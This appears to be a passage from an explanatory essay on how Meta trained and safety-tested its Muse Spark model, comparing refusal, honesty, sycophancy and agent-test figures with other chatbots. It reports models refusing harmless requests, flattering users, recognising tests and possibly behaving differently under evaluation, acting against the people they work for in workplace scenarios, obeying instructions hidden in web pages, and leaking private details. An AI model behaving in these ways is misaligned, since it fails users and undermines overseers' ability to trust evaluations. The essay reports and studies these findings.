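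A reward like this avoids the problem of raters who prefer a fluent wrong answer, but it works only where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics. No correct answer exists for how a chatbot should respond to a teenager who flirts with it, or how much it should tell a nurse about overdoses. Developers still have to decide what they want in those cases and find examples or judgements that express it.

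Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data for health questions. Physicians are more likely than the contract raters who judged medical answers for Google in 2023 to notice a wrong dose.

Muse Spark's safety training could be separated from the rest of its training. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares the finished model with a "helpful-only" version that had no alignment training. Researchers use that version to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Meta could also measure the effect of alignment training directly by asking both versions the same questions.

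Two documents set the aims of training. An internal behaviour specification covers qualities such as honesty and following instructions in the right order of priority. A content safety policy defines what the chatbot must not produce, when it should refuse and what a safe answer looks like. The policy applies equally to research versions of the model and to the Meta AI product, so the researchers trained towards the same rules that the product team enforced.

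Meta said in April that it also filters its models' training text, whereas Llama 2's developers had chosen to leave toxic material in.

### Who decides whether a Muse model is safe

The safety report lists as its authors a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" within Meta Superintelligence Labs and an AI security team. The people who study how the model should behave and those who try to break it therefore appear to belong to one team in the lab that builds the model. In June, Meta (2026) published a report signed by the same team on a later version with a more powerful reasoning mode. That report lists Summer Yue and Nathaniel Li as contacts.

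Two people were mainly responsible for deciding how risky Muse Spark was: Wang, who was chief AI officer and also ran the laboratory, and the director of alignment and risk. Staff from the legal, policy, risk and compliance departments took part in a review that ended with sign-off on the decision.

This gives a safety specialist a more definite role in the decision than Google's reviewers had at the launch of Bard. It also lets the head of the laboratory judge his own product. The two agreed about Muse Spark, so that case doesn't show whether the director had enough authority to decide the outcome of a disagreement.

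Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta may release a model only if its risk is "moderate or lower" with protections in place. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark's capabilities in biology and chemistry would help someone make a weapon, so it classified the unprotected model as "high risk". It then added refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse, and concluded that these had reduced the risk enough to meet the framework's standard.

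Meta began testing before the model was finished and continued at regular intervals. Before the general release, it gave early versions to a small share of its users, with the protections for biology and chemistry already on. Outside companies ran some of the tests, and an external red team found a handful of ways around the safeguards. Meta fixed most of these gaps before the launch.

The published report is dated 28 April, 20 days after Meta released the model. Meta's decision makers presumably saw the results before the release, but outsiders could not examine them until the chatbot was already in use.

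The report also gives no quantitative results on ordinary content safety, though it contains many figures on biological weapons and hacking. Meta says only that it set internal thresholds, guided partly by how competing systems performed, and met them before release. After the dispute over Meta's content standards, readers might have wanted to know how often Meta AI broke the rules on conversations with minors.

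### Muse Spark and Gemini on refusals

Meta ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results, shown as percentages in the table, allow a rare comparison of what Meta and Google had taught their models by early 2026.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused dangerous biology prompts | 98 (Meta AI) | 75 | 95 | about 60 |
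| Gave in to a persistent attacker | 45 | 38 | 32 | 82 |
| Refused harmless prompts, general test | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Refused harmless prompts about cybersecurity | 11 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Stayed honest under pressure | 89 | 90 | 83 | 44 |

Gemini seldom refused harmless requests, but it also refused fewer dangerous ones, and a persistent attacker could usually get it to comply. Giving helpfulness a large weight in the reward would likely produce a pattern like this, but so could other choices, such as a narrower policy on what to refuse. Claude refused almost all the dangerous biology prompts and only 2% of the harmless prompts in the general test, which suggests that helpfulness and refusing dangerous requests conflict less than one might think.

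The comparison on dangerous biology is not quite fair to Google, because Meta tested its own finished product, Meta AI, with all its safeguards. It tested the competing models through the services developers use, without any protections their makers add to consumer apps. Gemini app users may get more refusals than the table shows.

A test's rules can also favour the company that runs it, as they probably did for Llama 2-Chat. Biosecurity experts had marked 63 questions in a virology set as ones a chatbot should refuse. When Meta ran the test, Meta AI refused 87% of them, Claude 48%, GPT-5.4 9% and Gemini 2%. Gaps this large probably reflect differences in the companies' policies as much as in how well they carry them out. Many such questions concern practical laboratory work that could help either a terrorist or a scientist developing a vaccine.

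Meta's strictness therefore hinders legitimate researchers, and the company says it may explore giving them special access. None of the false-refusal figures Meta highlights is specific to biology, so they don't show how often Meta AI refuses ordinary biologists' requests.

The Muse Spark model refused 11% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while Meta AI's quick mode refused 30%. The product adds standing instructions and filters to the model, so most of the extra caution came from outside the training. Successful attacks in the same field fell only from 9.0% to 8.2% when Meta tested the product instead of the bare model. The safeguards may be worth having for other reasons, but on these two measures they made the product slightly safer and much less useful. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests trying more borderline examples in training before adding filters.

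The table's last row comes from a test of whether models lie under pressure. Gemini did badly on it but had the best score of the four on a set of short factual questions. Google post-trained the first Gemini for factual accuracy in 2023, which may help explain that score if later versions received similar training. A model that knows the right answer may still not give it when a user or an instruction pushes the other way.

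By then, Google DeepMind had been in charge of both Gemini's training and the Gemini app team for more than a year. Shah and Farquhar reported that by July 2026 its long-term safety researchers were no longer reluctant to work on Gemini's current priorities.

### Flattery and recognizing tests

Preference training can teach a model to agree with people, a habit researchers call sycophancy, because raters and voters may enjoy agreement. On Meta's internal test, Muse Spark was sycophantic 63% of the time, compared with 66% for Gemini, 52% for Claude and 48% for GPT-5.4. Muse Spark's rate fell to 50% inside Meta AI, where it had standing instructions and reasoned for longer. Meta doesn't attribute the habit to a particular part of training, but it would be hard to detect with a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena, because the chatbot flatters the same people who vote.

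Muse Spark also often recognized when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that it did so at the highest rate Apollo had observed in any model. In Meta's own testing, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 20% of samples from public benchmarks and 2% of samples from internal ones. One explanation is that the training text included public tests or discussions of them.

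If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, its score doesn't reliably predict how it will treat ordinary users. Meta looked for this in 20 evaluations and found evidence in three that recognizing the test had affected the model's behaviour. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. Meta also acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could shape its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out.

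In 2025 Meta's staff matched Llama 4 models to benchmarks. A model that can tell a benchmark from a real conversation poses a related problem, because it might do the matching itself even if nobody intended it to. Keeping test prompts private, as Google's separate testing group did for the first Gemini, helps with both problems. Meta's much lower figure for internal tests supports that approach.

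Meta asked Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, for feedback on its own training. Researchers interviewed the model before release and again during use, and had it comment on its training data. Such feedback might reveal contradictory examples that people had missed. But training also shapes the model's answers about training, so favorable answers would be weak evidence that the training was good.

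### From chatbots to agents

Several of Muse Spark's worst results concerned work as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a calendar. In April Meta considered these tests a baseline for the future, because Meta AI could not yet do most of what they assumed:

- In invented workplace scenarios that tempt a model to act against the people it works for, Muse Spark took harmful actions 48% of the time and Gemini 51%. GPT-5.4 and Claude never did.
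- Instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page, took control of Muse Spark in 12% of attempts on one test. The other three models ranged from 0.2% to 3%.
- In a test of privacy with five attempts per task, Muse Spark disclosed 78% of the personal details in at least one unsuitable context. Claude did slightly worse, at 83%, and Gemini much better, at 25%.

The privacy test shows why helpfulness can be a fault. An assistant that knows about a user's illness should mention it to a doctor and leave it out of a message to a landlord. Rewarding the model for including every relevant detail teaches it to tell the doctor, but may make it harder to teach it not to tell the landlord. Muse Spark and Claude were better than the other models at including the details a task needed.

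Meta then began to sell agents. In September 2026 it published *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, in which Sheasha (2026), an engineering executive of the laboratory, hoped to show readers "how — and how much" they could trust Muse. The next model, Muse Wonder, prepares insurance claims, reviews leases and writes software. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta trained it not to share private information without permission and designed it to check with users before important actions.

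These aims closely match the weaknesses Meta's alignment team had measured in April, which is some evidence that the team's findings influenced later training. Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date". It published a model card assessing the most serious risks but said the full report, with additional safety evaluations, would come later, so outsiders would again get part of the evidence after people had started using the model. They can't verify Meta's claim about alignment until they can compare the new privacy figure with the old 78%. Meta itself recommends that a person confirm any action that can't be undone.
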